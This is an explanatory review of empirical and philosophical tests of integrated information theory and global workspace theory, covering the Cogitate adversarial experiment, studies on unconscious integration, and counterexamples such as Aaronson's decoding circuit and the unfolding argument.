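According to *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, a newer version of the index, PCI^ST, performs about as well as the original and is much faster to compute. This speed makes bedside use more practical, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about unresponsive patients with high scores.

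### Integration in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain in much finer spatial detail than scalp electrodes, but it measures slow changes in blood oxygen and usually records spontaneous activity. Tagliazucchi and colleagues used fMRI to study sleep. They treated two areas as connected if their signals rose and fell together, then measured how easily the resulting network split into groups with many internal connections and few between them. This property, called modularity, increased in the deeper stages of NREM sleep but not in the lightest. It also rose with the slow electrical waves of deep sleep.

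Greater separation between groups suggests less integration, as the theory predicts. But Tagliazucchi and colleagues caution that modularity is not Φ, because correlations between areas can change even when the areas' influence on one another does not. They also could not have calculated Φ from the scans, because even 100 regions can be divided in two in more than 10²⁹ ways.

Information decomposition can separate synergy from redundancy in brain scans. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) used it in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by integrated information decomposition* to study scans of volunteers under general anaesthesia and of patients with disorders of consciousness. Their measure adds redundancy back to the whole-minus-sum score, so that shared information no longer counts against integration. They first identified a network of regions that gathers synergistic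 information from specialised areas, combines it and distributes it widely. Integration within this network was lower in both the anaesthetised volunteers and the patients than in healthy, awake people, and it rose again when the volunteers recovered from the anaesthetic.

The study suggests that the loss of integration is more than a loss of correlation, and it describes the network in terms from both workspace theory and integrated information theory. It has the limits of any study that records brain activity without intervening, and its result depends on one of several competing definitions of redundancy.

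### A joint test of two theories

Few theories of consciousness predict that distant brain areas communicate as well in deep sleep as in wakefulness, so the fall in PCI does little to decide between them. Proponents of integrated information theory and of global workspace theory therefore planned an adversarial collaboration, an experiment in which rivals agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in the *Nature* paper *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They belong to the Cogitate consortium, in which researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

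The experiment involved 256 people. Researchers scanned 120 with fMRI and recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of another 102 using magnetoencephalography (MEG). The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. Letters were irrelevant when people were looking for faces and objects, and vice versa. This let the researchers study images that people saw but did not have to report.

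Each theory made predictions about where the brain represents an image, what happens while the image stays in view, and which areas interact.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Mostly at the back of the cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category in both places, orientation reliably only at the back |
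| What happens while it lasts? | Activity at the back continues | Prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some continuing activity at the back, no second ignition |
| Which areas interact? | Areas at the back stay synchronised | Prefrontal and visual areas synchronise briefly after about 0.3 seconds | Neither pattern on the planned measure |

To test the first prediction, the researchers trained a program to tell whether people were seeing faces or objects from their brain activity. It was right more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time using prefrontal electrodes, compared with 50% for guessing. But it could not tell from the prefrontal electrodes whether a face was turned left, right or forward. MEG recordings of the prefrontal cortex gave 35% accuracy for orientation, compared with 33% for guessing,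 and even this small signal may have leaked from areas further back. People could clearly see which way the faces were turned, so either the workspace does not broadcast everything they experienced or the recordings missed part of what it broadcast.

The results on duration were better for integrated information theory, though weaker than a "pass" suggests. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible. Eight of the 53 that responded particularly to faces did so. Information about a face's orientation also faded after half a second, even when the face remained on the screen.

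Of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted ignitions at both the image's appearance and its disappearance. Ferrante and colleagues did find responses to both events in visual areas, so their method could detect that pattern. With a looser search, they found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both, but after 0.15 seconds, earlier than the theory predicts.

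The planned test of synchrony measured whether signals from two areas kept a steady timing relative to each other. Integrated information theory predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised with areas that respond to faces or objects while the image was visible. The observed synchrony was brief, occurred only at low frequencies, and mostly reflected both areas reacting to the same image. The prefrontal synchrony that workspace theory predicted did not appear in the electrode recordings, while MEG showed only early, low-frequency synchrony for faces. Ferrante and colleagues then tested whether the strength of two signals rose and fell together. On this measure, visual areas did interact with the prefrontal cortex at about the predicted time, but interactions among areas at the back of the brain were still brief. This favours workspace theory, but the researchers added the analysis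 after the planned one had failed.

### How each side answered

*No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) describes the replies in the study's supplement. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi accepted that the synchrony results did not support integrated information theory, but argued that the data could not refute it either. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered, compared with several hundred in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers had also relaxed a rule to include electrodes without sustained activity. Boly, Koch and Tononi added that the relevant synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had expected.

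The shortage of electrodes is a serious problem, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge. The suggestion about frequencies is weaker, because it changes the prediction after the results were known. Synchrony is also not part of the definition of φs, which depends on what units could cause. The theory's proponents had to assume separately that such causal power would produce sustained synchrony in a living brain. The experiment can count against that assumption without refuting the theory's mathematics.

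Dehaene took the prefrontal response to each new image and the later analysis of signal strength as support for workspace theory. He attributed the unfavourable results to where the electrodes were and how coarse their signals are. Coarse signals might explain the missing orientation information, because neighbouring prefrontal neurons can represent different features and an electrode averages over many of them. They explain the missing second ignition less well, because the same recordings picked up the first one clearly.

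Dehaene also questioned whether people experienced each image for the whole time it was on the screen. If their minds had moved on after half a second, its disappearance might not have entered the workspace. Both sides had agreed before the experiment that people would consciously see the images, and a separate memory test supported this for both relevant and irrelevant images. But remembering an image does not prove continuous awareness of it. To defend the prediction, Dehaene would need evidence that people did not notice the images disappear. If they did notice, their experience changed without the ignition that workspace theory requires.

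*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. That is a fair reading of the planned synchrony test, but it is too generous to the theory that predicted a second ignition, which did not appear. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans for tests in monkeys and mice. Single-neuron recordings, which the human study lacked, would help with the problem of coarse signals.

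### How to score such a test

Chis-Ciure mainly objects that theorists can count a successful prediction as support for their whole theory but blame a failed one on the electrodes, the frequency band or another detail. He proposes the Reach Principle, under which a success supports a part of a theory only if the corresponding failure would have counted against that part.

Suppose sustained synchrony has an 80% chance of occurring under one theory and a 40% chance under its rival. Finding synchrony then favours the first theory. Not finding it favours the rival, because its absence has a 20% chance under the first theory and a 60% chance under the rival. If a theory's mathematical core and the rival make synchrony equally likely, no result on synchrony can support that core over the rival.

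Real theories of consciousness rarely provide such probabilities, so Chis-Ciure asks researchers to write a table before the experiment. For each possible outcome, the table would list which part of the theory the outcome counts against and what the theory's proponents have agreed to change. They could still revise the theory afterwards, but earlier evidence would support only the parts of the new version that stayed the same.

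Chis-Ciure then examines the synchrony prediction in the Cogitate study. The study's planning documents set criteria for passing and failing but left the details unclear. For example, one table required synchrony for all three image durations, while the detailed plan excluded the half-second images. The table also did not specify which frequencies counted, although the *Nature* article says the prediction concerned the high-frequency gamma band. Chis-Ciure concludes that, if the data were good enough, the failure counts only against the theory's proposal about connections at the back of the cortex. But if the prediction had succeeded, no document would have stopped the theory's proponents from claiming the result as a success for its mathematical core.

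Chis-Ciure accepts the obvious objection that rational theorists should lose more confidence in a doubtful technical assumption than in a well-supported core. His rule requires only that the core lose some support from a failure, not that it lose as much as it would gain from a success. The rule therefore determines which claims a result can support, but not how strongly it supports them.

### Proxy and approximation

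The same question arises for PCI, whose success could support either a strong or a weak version of integrated information theory. *Integrated information theory* distinguishes the strong version, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities in every physical system, from weak versions, which look for measures of brain activity that help to explain consciousness in particular circumstances, as the dynamic core hypothesis did. A weak version could be right about sleep and anaesthesia even if Φ were the wrong quantity.

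PCI would bear more directly on the strong theory if it approximated Φ. That would require exact definitions of both quantities and a known limit on the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's in this sense, because physicists can calculate the largest error that would result from using it to predict a rocket's path. A country's gross domestic product is only a proxy for its standard of living, because it gives some information about how well people live but no formula connects the two.

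PCI is a proxy for Φ, but version 4.0 does not assign brains a definite Φ, because they have memory at the scales researchers usually model. *Integrated information theory* notes that researchers have related PCI to an earlier version of Φ in small networks of logic gates, but this does not establish how large the error could be for a brain. The paper also says that such proxies reflect at most two of the theory's six axioms, integration and information.

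Suppose influence flows only one way through a network of many units that respond differently and at different times. A pulse at the start would cause a widespread, varied response, so a measure like PCI could be high. But φs would be zero, as it is for any one-way network.

Workspace theorists can also claim the PCI results as support, because broadcasting requires distant areas to communicate and to be able to produce many different patterns. Both low-scoring responses show that this ability has broken down. If the response to the pulse stays local, nothing is broadcast. If the pulse sets off the same slow wave everywhere, the areas respond together but can't carry specific content.

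Chis-Ciure's principle also limits how much these results support strong integrated information theory. If PCI had stayed high in dreamless sleep, the theory's defenders could reasonably have replied that PCI is not Φ. The fall in PCI supports the weak theory more, because that theory is about measurable complexity in the brain and its defenders could not have explained away a high PCI in the same way.

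## Whether stimuli can be integrated without awareness

If integration is sufficient for consciousness, the brain should not be able to integrate anything unconsciously. Researchers test this by hiding stimuli from awareness and looking for signs that the brain has combined them anyway. Ventriloquism is not a counterexample, because the audience sees the puppet and hears the voice, and is unaware only of how the brain combined them. *Information integration without awareness* (Mudrik, Faivre and Koch, 2014) counts two stimuli as integrated only if the result could not come from processing each one separately. Whether two digits match, for example, depends on both.

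Some integration in this sense is clearly unconscious. Even detecting the slant of a line requires the visual system to combine signals from several neighbouring places. Researchers disagree about more demanding cases, such as relating one object to another, one word to the next, or a sight to a sound.

### Hiding a stimulus

In masking, researchers show a picture for about 30 milliseconds and follow it with a mask, which is another image, such as a scrambled photograph. If the mask appears 10 milliseconds after the picture vanishes, people usually report seeing nothing, but if the gap is 200 milliseconds, they usually see the picture.

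Continuous flash suppression can hide an image for longer. Rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye make an image shown to the other impossible to detect (Faivre, Berthet and Kouider, 2014, *Sustained invisibility through crowding and continuous flash suppression*). The image eventually becomes visible, and *Breaking continuous flash suppression* (Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen, 2014) reviews studies that treat the time this takes as a measure of access to awareness.

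Researchers then check whether the stimulus was invisible. They can ask people to rate its visibility, often on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, or make them guess something about it, such as whether it was upright or upside down. They often express the accuracy of these guesses as d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero when the guesses are no better than chance. Prieto and colleagues found that different measures of awareness were highly correlated but still led to different conclusions about how much people had processed unconsciously.

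A convincing experiment must also hide both stimuli. If people consciously hear a sound while a picture is hidden, then under global workspace theory the brain can broadcast the sound to the unconscious process handling the picture. Mudrik and colleagues noted in 2014 that nearly all experiments on combining senses had this weakness.

### Selecting people who score at chance

Even a good test of awareness can mislead researchers if they use it to decide whose results to analyse. Suppose 100 volunteers all see a masked word just well enough to guess its category correctly 55% of the time. In a test of 40 trials, about 32 of them will score 50% or less by chance. These 32 will average about 46% and look completely unaware, although they see the word as well as the others do. If this slight awareness helps them to recognise a related word afterwards, a researcher who analyses only their results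 will mistake a conscious effect for an unconscious one.

This is an example of regression to the mean. A second test would reveal the mistake, because the same 32 people would average about 55% again. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2017) describes how researchers select trials and items in the same way. In one study of motion, they analysed only trials with the lowest of four awareness ratings. In a study of visual search, they kept only the patterns that people had failed to recognise afterwards. Attention and judgement fluctuate, so a rating can be too low on a particular trial, just as a test score can.

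This mistake produces false evidence for unconscious integration, so it cannot explain experiments that find none. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) argue that shared standards for defining and testing unconscious processing would help researchers avoid such mistakes, and they cite several findings that did not replicate.

### Incongruous scenes

One of the best-known findings came from an experiment Mudrik, Breska, Lamy and Deouell published in 2011. The Association for Psychological Science explains in *The Unconscious Has a Mind of Its Own* that volunteers looked at flickering patterns with one eye while the other eye received a scene, such as a woman putting food into an oven or, in the incongruous version, a chessboard. People pressed a button sooner when the scene was incongruous, apparently because their brains had related the object to its setting before they could see either.

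In *Scene Integration Without Awareness*, Moors, Boelens and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments to try to reproduce the finding that incongruous scenes reach awareness sooner than congruous ones. They found no convincing evidence of this effect. They also considered whether simple visual differences between the pictures could have caused the earlier result.

In *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes*, Mudrik and Koch (2013) used masking to hide scenes, such as a man pouring coffee into a mug or a roll of toilet paper. People were then slower to judge whether a visible scene made sense if the hidden one had been incongruous. This result did not hold up either. In *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited*, Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues (2021) conclude from later behavioural and fMRI studies that people need awareness to relate an object to its scene.

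Even a reliable effect would have been ambiguous. Mudrik and colleagues suggested in 2014 that an unusual setting may make an object harder to identify. If basketball players are throwing a watermelon, the brain may register the players and something green without identifying the green object. The unresolved scene might then attract attention and become visible sooner, even though the brain has not combined the players and the watermelon.

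Several claims about language and arithmetic have also failed to replicate. Hirschhorn and colleagues cite a failed replication of an experiment in which people had seemed to read hidden sentences of four or five words. There was no effect even for two-word phrases. Tal and Mudrik (2024) re-examined a 2012 finding that people could do arithmetic by following invisible instructions. They found no effect in two experiments with high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect.

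### Sight, sound and touch

Baars claimed in 2002 that the brain needs consciousness to integrate several senses. In a few experiments since then, researchers have presented awake people with two stimuli and hidden both from awareness. In one, whether a hidden written digit matched a hidden spoken digit affected how people responded to what came next, but only after they had practised the task consciously. In another, which Scott and colleagues published in 2018, people seemed to learn associations between a hidden written word and a hidden spoken word without any such practice.

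In *Unconscious multisensory integration*, Frumento, Preatoni and colleagues (2024) tested sight and touch together. Volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and were shown a circle on one foot, given a weak electrical pulse there, or both at once. The researchers first found the weakest circle and pulse each person could detect, then made some stimuli 15% weaker than that and others 15% stronger. Eight people judged which of two stimuli was more intense.

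If the brain weights each sense by its reliability, the smallest difference that people can detect using both senses should satisfy

1 / *d*²(both) = 1 / *d*²(sight) + 1 / *d*²(touch)

where *d* is the smallest detectable difference. For the perceptible stimuli, it was 3.01 for sight and 2.95 for touch, so the formula predicts 2.11 for both together. The volunteers did slightly better, at 1.86. They were also right on 79% of trials with both stimuli, compared with about 70% for either alone.

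When the stimuli were too weak to notice, the model fitted the data badly. People were right on 55% of trials with both stimuli, significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing, and they did not beat chance with either stimulus alone. Frumento and colleagues interpret this as a sign of integration, but testing for integration requires comparing performance with two stimuli to performance with one, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.67). Eight people are also too few to measure such a small effect well. Even a clear advantage for two stimuli might arise without integration, because people had two chances to detect a faint signal.

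The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 12 people. A standard comparison of responses to one and two hidden stimuli showed no sign of integration. They then separated the recordings into four components. About 190 to 260 milliseconds after the stimuli appeared, one component, from an area known to combine senses, responded differently to the hidden pair than to either stimulus alone.

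This result is suggestive, but Frumento and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and accept that they have not ruled out a simple sum of the responses to sight and touch. They also excluded the 23% of hidden-pair trials in which people's answers showed that they had noticed something. This was a sensible precaution, but it is the kind of selection Shanks warns about, because some of the remaining trials may have involved slight awareness too.

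### Related and unrelated objects

Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (*Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, 2025) compared visible and hidden stimuli more directly. They showed people pairs of pictures that were either related, such as a camera and a tripod, or unrelated, such as fireworks and chewing gum. In the first two experiments, a second, clearly visible pair then gradually appeared, and people judged whether its objects were related. If people had registered whether the first pair was related, they should have responded faster when both pairs were related or both were unrelated.

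In the other three experiments, the researchers showed one pair and measured the N400, a brain wave that is usually stronger when things don't fit together in meaning.

| Experiment | Pair of interest | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | 12 | Responses 164 milliseconds faster after a pair of the same kind |
| 2 | Hidden | 25 | No effect, with averages only 1 millisecond apart |
| 3 | Hidden | 24 | No detectable difference in the N400 |
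| 4 | Hidden | 45 | No detectable difference in the N400 |
| 5 | Visible | 12 | Stronger N400 for unrelated pairs |

A failure to find an effect can mean that there is none or that the experiment was too weak to detect it. Palgi and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are without an effect and with one. The data were about 34 times more likely without an effect in experiment 2, and about 12 times more likely in experiment 4. In experiment 3 the ratio was only 1.6, which is close to no evidence either way.

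People saw the pictures for 30 milliseconds in both experiments 4 and 5, and only the gap before the mask changed, from 10 to 200 milliseconds. So the exposure was long enough for the brain to relate the objects, at least if nothing interrupted it. A computer program could also distinguish related from unrelated pairs using the brain recordings from experiment 5, but not those from experiments 3 and 4.

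In experiment 4, when people judged whether the hidden objects were related, their average d′ was slightly above zero, at 0.12, even though they were right only 49% of the time. They could not tell whether hidden pictures were upright. The positive d′ might reflect a trace of information about the relation, but it is too small and inconsistent to support either side.

The experiments are good evidence that masking prevents people from relating two new objects, but they don't show which step it disrupts. The brain may have failed to identify either object, or to process two objects at the same time, in which case it had nothing to integrate. Palgi and colleagues acknowledge that their case would be stronger if they had also found some unconscious effect of the hidden pictures. If each object alone had influenced people's responses but the relation between them had not, the failure would clearly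 be one of integration.

### Windows of integration

Mudrik and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the farther apart two things are, the more the brain needs consciousness to combine them. They call the greatest distance over which the brain can combine two things an integration window. The distance can be in space, time or meaning, and distance in meaning depends on how complex the relation is. For example, the brain could unconsciously combine two words that belong to the same category, but not understand a whole sentence. They also expected consciousness to be important for combining information from several senses and for learning new associations.

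In a study of chess players, researchers masked small boards with the king either in check or not. The masked boards affected the later responses of experts but not novices. The experts had presumably learned these patterns consciously over years of play, so consciousness may be needed to set up a way of combining information that the brain can later use without it. This would also fit the experiment with spoken and written digits, in which integration without awareness depended on conscious practice.

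Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed studies published since 2013 and found "suggestive though insufficient evidence" for the hypothesis. People generally integrated hidden stimuli across areas of the visual field smaller than 3 degrees, about the width of two fingers at arm's length. Above 4 degrees, the findings conflicted. The evidence on integration over time was also mixed. In one experiment, the brain's electrical activity suggested that people unconsciously combined words over short intervals but not long ones. Two other studies reported integration over 1.3 and 3.3 seconds.

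One difficulty is that the distances tend to vary together. In the experiment with words, longer intervals also contained more words, so either the time or the amount of meaning could have been the obstacle. The two studies with long intervals involved grammar and simple visual patterns, which may be less demanding than meaning. Hirschhorn and colleagues suggest that the brain can bridge a longer interval when the relation is simpler. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a surprising result at one distance can be explained by a difference in another. The review also accepted each study's conclusions as reported, and the field's replication record gives reason to doubt some of them.

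A proper test of the hypothesis changes one distance and keeps everything else the same. Van Opstal and Rooyakkers (2022) did this for space in *Unconscious information integration*. They replicated an earlier finding of unconscious integration and showed that it depended on the size of the area containing the stimuli. According to Palgi and colleagues, the stimuli were letters, and people integrated them only when the area was small. This supports the hypothesis better than a comparison of unrelated studies does. It might also explain Palgi and colleagues' negative result, because their stimuli were about 7 degrees wide.

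The size of the window also seems to depend on how researchers hide the stimuli. Hirschhorn and colleagues found reports of integration across 7 to 13 degrees when people missed a stimulus because they were attending to something else. Results with masking were mixed, and flash suppression seemed to allow the least integration. On Lamme's theory, people may experience a stimulus they did not attend to but be unable to report it, so integration across the largest windows might not be unconscious. Nartker and colleagues found that people who deny noticing something often know where it was, which is another reason to be cautious about calling this integration unconscious.

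Masking and flash suppression create a different problem, because they usually weaken the brain's response to a stimulus as well as hiding it. A weak signal may not travel far enough or last long enough to combine with another. The windows for integrating unconscious stimuli would then be smaller even if consciousness contributed nothing to integration.

### Combining stimuli and being an integrated system

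A reliable case of unconscious integration would count most directly against theories that say the brain needs consciousness to combine information. If people can combine a sight and a touch they are unaware of, Baars's claim about the senses is false. Workspace theory as a whole could survive, and Frumento and colleagues note that a recent version already allows the brain to combine senses before a content becomes conscious. Such a case also would not show that consciousness plays no part in integration. Mudrik and colleagues compare that inference to arguing that legs have nothing to do with movement because some animals move without them.

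It would tell us less about integrated information theory, because combining two stimuli is not the same as having a high φs. A one-way network can combine two inputs thoroughly and still have a φs of zero. A system can also have a high φs without combining any stimuli, as the brain of someone dreaming in a dark, quiet room presumably does.

The volunteers in these experiments are also awake. They don't experience the two pictures, but their brains remain highly integrated and they experience plenty of other things. An unconscious effect of the pictures therefore doesn't refute the claim that integration is sufficient for consciousness. Refuting that claim would take a highly integrated system without experience. The effect would refute only the cruder claim that whenever signals converge and produce a joint result, someone experiences that result.

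Mudrik and colleagues describe two ways integrated information theory could allow for unconscious integration. The brain might combine the stimuli in a one-way network, though they consider this unlikely because such networks are inefficient and untypical of brains. Alternatively, a small group of neurons outside the main complex might combine them. This group could form a complex of its own, with a much lower φs than the main one, and influence the person's behavior without contributing to their experience.

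Under the second explanation, the small group would have a slight experience of its own, because it is a complex. Mudrik and colleagues therefore call this "minimally conscious" integration rather than unconscious integration. A volunteer who reports seeing nothing would be right about their own experience, but the report would not be evidence about the group's experience. To test the explanation, researchers would need to identify the neurons that combine the stimuli and estimate their φs without relying on the volunteer's report.

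## Highly integrated systems that seem unconscious

Critics of integrated information theory have tried to show that integration is not sufficient for consciousness. Because nobody can check directly whether a machine has experience, these critics look for systems that score highly on the theory's measure of integration but that hardly anyone would believe are conscious.

### A decoding circuit

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the best-known example in *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). He describes a circuit that takes a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and calculates the polynomial's value at as many points as there are numbers. For the list 3, 2, 4, the polynomial is 3 + 2x + 4x², and its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 23 and 45. Changing any number in the list changes all three values. CD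 and DVD players correct errors using codes that rely on this kind of calculation.

Aaronson used an early form of Φ, which considers every way of dividing the units into two groups, A and B:

Φ(A,B) = H(B's output when A's input is random and B's is fixed) + H(A's output when B's input is random and A's is fixed)

The measure then picks the division with the lowest value relative to the size of its smaller group. Suppose there are *n* units, each holding one of *p* possible numbers. Every division of the circuit ties for the lowest relative value, even though the total ranges from 2 log₂ *p* bits for separating one unit to *n* log₂ *p* bits for separating two halves. Aaronson broke the tie by making the circuit calculate half as many values and output each one twice. The result is

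Φ = (*n*/2) × log₂ *p*

This is half of all the information the units can hold, so doubling the number of units doubles Φ. Aaronson notes the irony that he had to make the circuit less integrated to guarantee it a high Φ.

The circuit runs one way, from input to output, so the current version of the theory would give it a φs of zero. Aaronson proposes repeatedly feeding the output back in as the next input. Another worry is that every unit in the circuit affects every other, while a real logic gate connects to only a few. He answers that expander graphs, sparse networks in which any small group of gates connects to a larger group, also spread information widely, even with three wires per gate. He did not calculate Φ for such a network but was confident it could be large.

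Aaronson allows that a large Φ may be necessary for consciousness. He denies that it is sufficient, because a big enough decoder would have a larger Φ than any person without seeming conscious.

### Tononi's grid

Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that even a flat square grid of exclusive-or (XOR) gates would be conscious, in a reply that Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. A square grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows, so a straight cut down the middle separates only 1,000 pairs of neighbours. On the older measure, a grid of *n* gates therefore has a Φ of about √*n*, and doubling Φ takes four times as many gates. In a single row of gates, a cut between two neighbours divides the system, so Φ stays small however long the row is.

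| Arrangement of two-state units | Φ for *n* units | Units needed for 85 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding circuit | About *n*/2 | 170 billion |
| Square grid | About √*n* | 7 billion trillion |
| Single row | Roughly constant | No number is enough |

The last column gives a rough comparison with a brain. The cortex and cerebellum have about 85 billion neurons, so if each neuron had two states, their Φ on this measure could not exceed 85 billion bits. A decoding circuit could match that limit by handling about 21 gigabytes at once. Nobody could build a grid large enough to do the same, but the theory is meant to hold for every possible system, and it implies that much smaller grids are conscious. In version 4.0, Φ also grows without limit as a grid gets bigger, even if every gate is off.

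Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, suggests that Φ may be a bad measure of integration. If so, consciousness might still depend on integration, properly measured. Perhaps so, but exclusive-or gates combine their inputs synergistically, so replacing Φ with a measure of synergy would not obviously help.

### Whether intuition counts

Tononi's first defence is that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replies that we need clear cases to establish what we mean by a word. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, we would replace the thermometer. He thinks it is just as clear that people are conscious and toasters are not, and that a theory that gets such cases wrong must be about something other than consciousness.

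Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, pointed out that we can feel heat in all sorts of objects, but each of us observes consciousness only in our own case. People who could feel heat only in an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot, because it has no plug. Aaronson agreed, and said that his clear cases concern observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This concession weakens his argument, because the question is whether something could be conscious without those signs.

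Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, go further and argue that a surprising prediction is not evidence against a theory unless it can be compared with something. This seems too lenient. If a theory implies something very implausible, we should want strong evidence for it, and the evidence for integrated information theory comes from brains. The fall in PCI during sleep and anaesthesia, for example, supports equally well weaker theories that have no implications for grids.

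Tononi also cites the cerebellum, which has more than four times as many neurons as the cortex but few connections between its modules. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Aaronson objects that Tononi can't treat the cerebellum's unconsciousness as a fact while dismissing the grid's as an intuition. Perhaps the cerebellum has a rich experience of its own that we never hear about.

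Reports from people without a cerebellum partly answer this. They say their experience has barely changed, which is good evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to their consciousness. This supports the theory's account of which parts of the brain are involved in a person's consciousness, but it doesn't show that weakly integrated tissue has no experience of its own, or that a strongly integrated grid has some. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, adds that a deliberately trivial theory, which equates consciousness with the amount of information travelling in loops, makes the same prediction about the cerebellum.

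Tononi's most unusual argument is that someone looking at a blank wall is aware of many locations and of how they are related, such as how far apart they are or which is to the left of another. He argues that something physical must account for this structure, and that a grid has the right causes and effects to do so. Aaronson replies that seeing a wall is different from being one, and that a rope also looks spatially structured, yet a row of gates is not conscious according to the theory. The argument is more persuasive as a claim about grid-like areas of the visual cortex, which might explain why space looks the way it does to someone already conscious. It gives much less reason to think that a grid on its own would experience anything.

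### An experience of empty space

The 2026 review *Integrated information theory* argues that the grid is less of a problem for the theory than it seems. If all the gates are off, they stay off, so whatever the grid experiences never changes. The theory implies that the grid would experience only empty space, with no objects, thoughts or sense of time. The review concludes that the grid would have only a minimal form of consciousness, however large its Φ. It proposes describing consciousness with several quantities instead of one.

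This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it doesn't remove the counterexample. An unchanging experience of empty space is still an experience, and the objection is that the grid has none. The reply also depends on the gates being off. If a single exclusive-or gate is on, it turns on its neighbours at the next step, and the pattern spreads. Aaronson's circuit would also keep changing as its output returned to its input. The argument that nothing ever happens would not apply to these systems, so the review would need to show that their changing experience was still minimal.

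### Unfolding a network

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) makes another objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about grids. It starts from the fact that a one-way network can give the same outputs for the same inputs as a network with feedback.

The pair of units that swap states at every step shows how a one-way network can reproduce the behavior of a network with feedback. If an engineer set the pair's starting states and read them after each of ten steps, the same readings could come from a row of eleven pairs, each passing its states, crossed over, to the next. No influence returns to an earlier pair. In version 4.0, the original pair has a φs of 2 ibits and the row has a φs of zero. The row uses more units and works for only ten steps, though a longer row would work for more. Larger networks can be converted to one-way networks in a similar way,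 and mathematicians have proved that one-way networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as desired.

The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they base on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two without looking inside them.
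4. Researchers can't assume in advance which internal activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to discover.

If a surgeon replaced the parts of a patient's brain that process sound with a one-way implant that sent the rest of the brain exactly the signals it would otherwise have received, the patient would still say that the rain sounds lovely. If supporters of integrated information theory accept that the patient still hears the rain, feedback is not necessary for hearing it. If they insist that the patient hears nothing, no report could show that they are right. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or outside science. They say the same of Lamme's recurrent processing theory if it holds that feedback itself makes processing conscious.

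The substitution also works in reverse. An engineer can add a high-Φ device to a one-way network, along with a second device that undoes the first one's effect on the output. The network behaves as before, but its Φ can be as high as the engineer likes. Doerig and colleagues describe a machine that reports seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it experiences the smell of ham.

The theory's supporters had already accepted the underlying mathematics. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, wrote that a one-way copy of a human brain, working for a limited time, would behave just like us but be a "perfect" zombie, with no experience at all. The dispute is about whether this makes the theory untestable.

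### Whether the argument proves too much

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, argue that the same reasoning would rule out nearly every theory of consciousness. They use Ned Block's imaginary robot Blockhead, which chooses what to say by searching an enormous table of prepared responses. Blockhead could behave just like a person without reasoning, remembering or deciding as a person does. It could also match the behaviour of a system with a global workspace. If identical behaviour makes integrated information theory untestable, then workspace theory seems untestable too.

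Doerig and colleagues deny this, because a one-way network can still broadcast. Each layer can copy a message to the next, and any other process can read it along the way. This is a good answer for unfolded networks, but Blockhead's table doesn't broadcast anything. They later replied that the table would also count as a workspace if we define the workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues answer that this is true only if "function" means nothing more than inputs and outputs. Theories such as global workspace theory are about the process that connects inputs to outputs.

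Kleiner and Hoel give a more general version of the problem. To test a theory, researchers compare the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience they infer from its behaviour. If the two can vary independently, changing the internal workings while keeping the behaviour the same will produce a mismatch. If the prediction depends entirely on the behaviour, the two will always match, so no experiment could refute the theory. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that a broad class of functionalist theories escapes this argument. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist theories have no special protection from it.

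If an argument rules out too much, at least one of its premises is probably wrong. The fourth is the most doubtful. Doctors first recognise many infections by their symptoms, but once they discover the microbe responsible, they can diagnose people who have no symptoms. Similarly, researchers validate PCI on people who can report their experiences and then apply it to patients who can't. Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories on humans first, using brain activity and people's own experience as well as behaviour.

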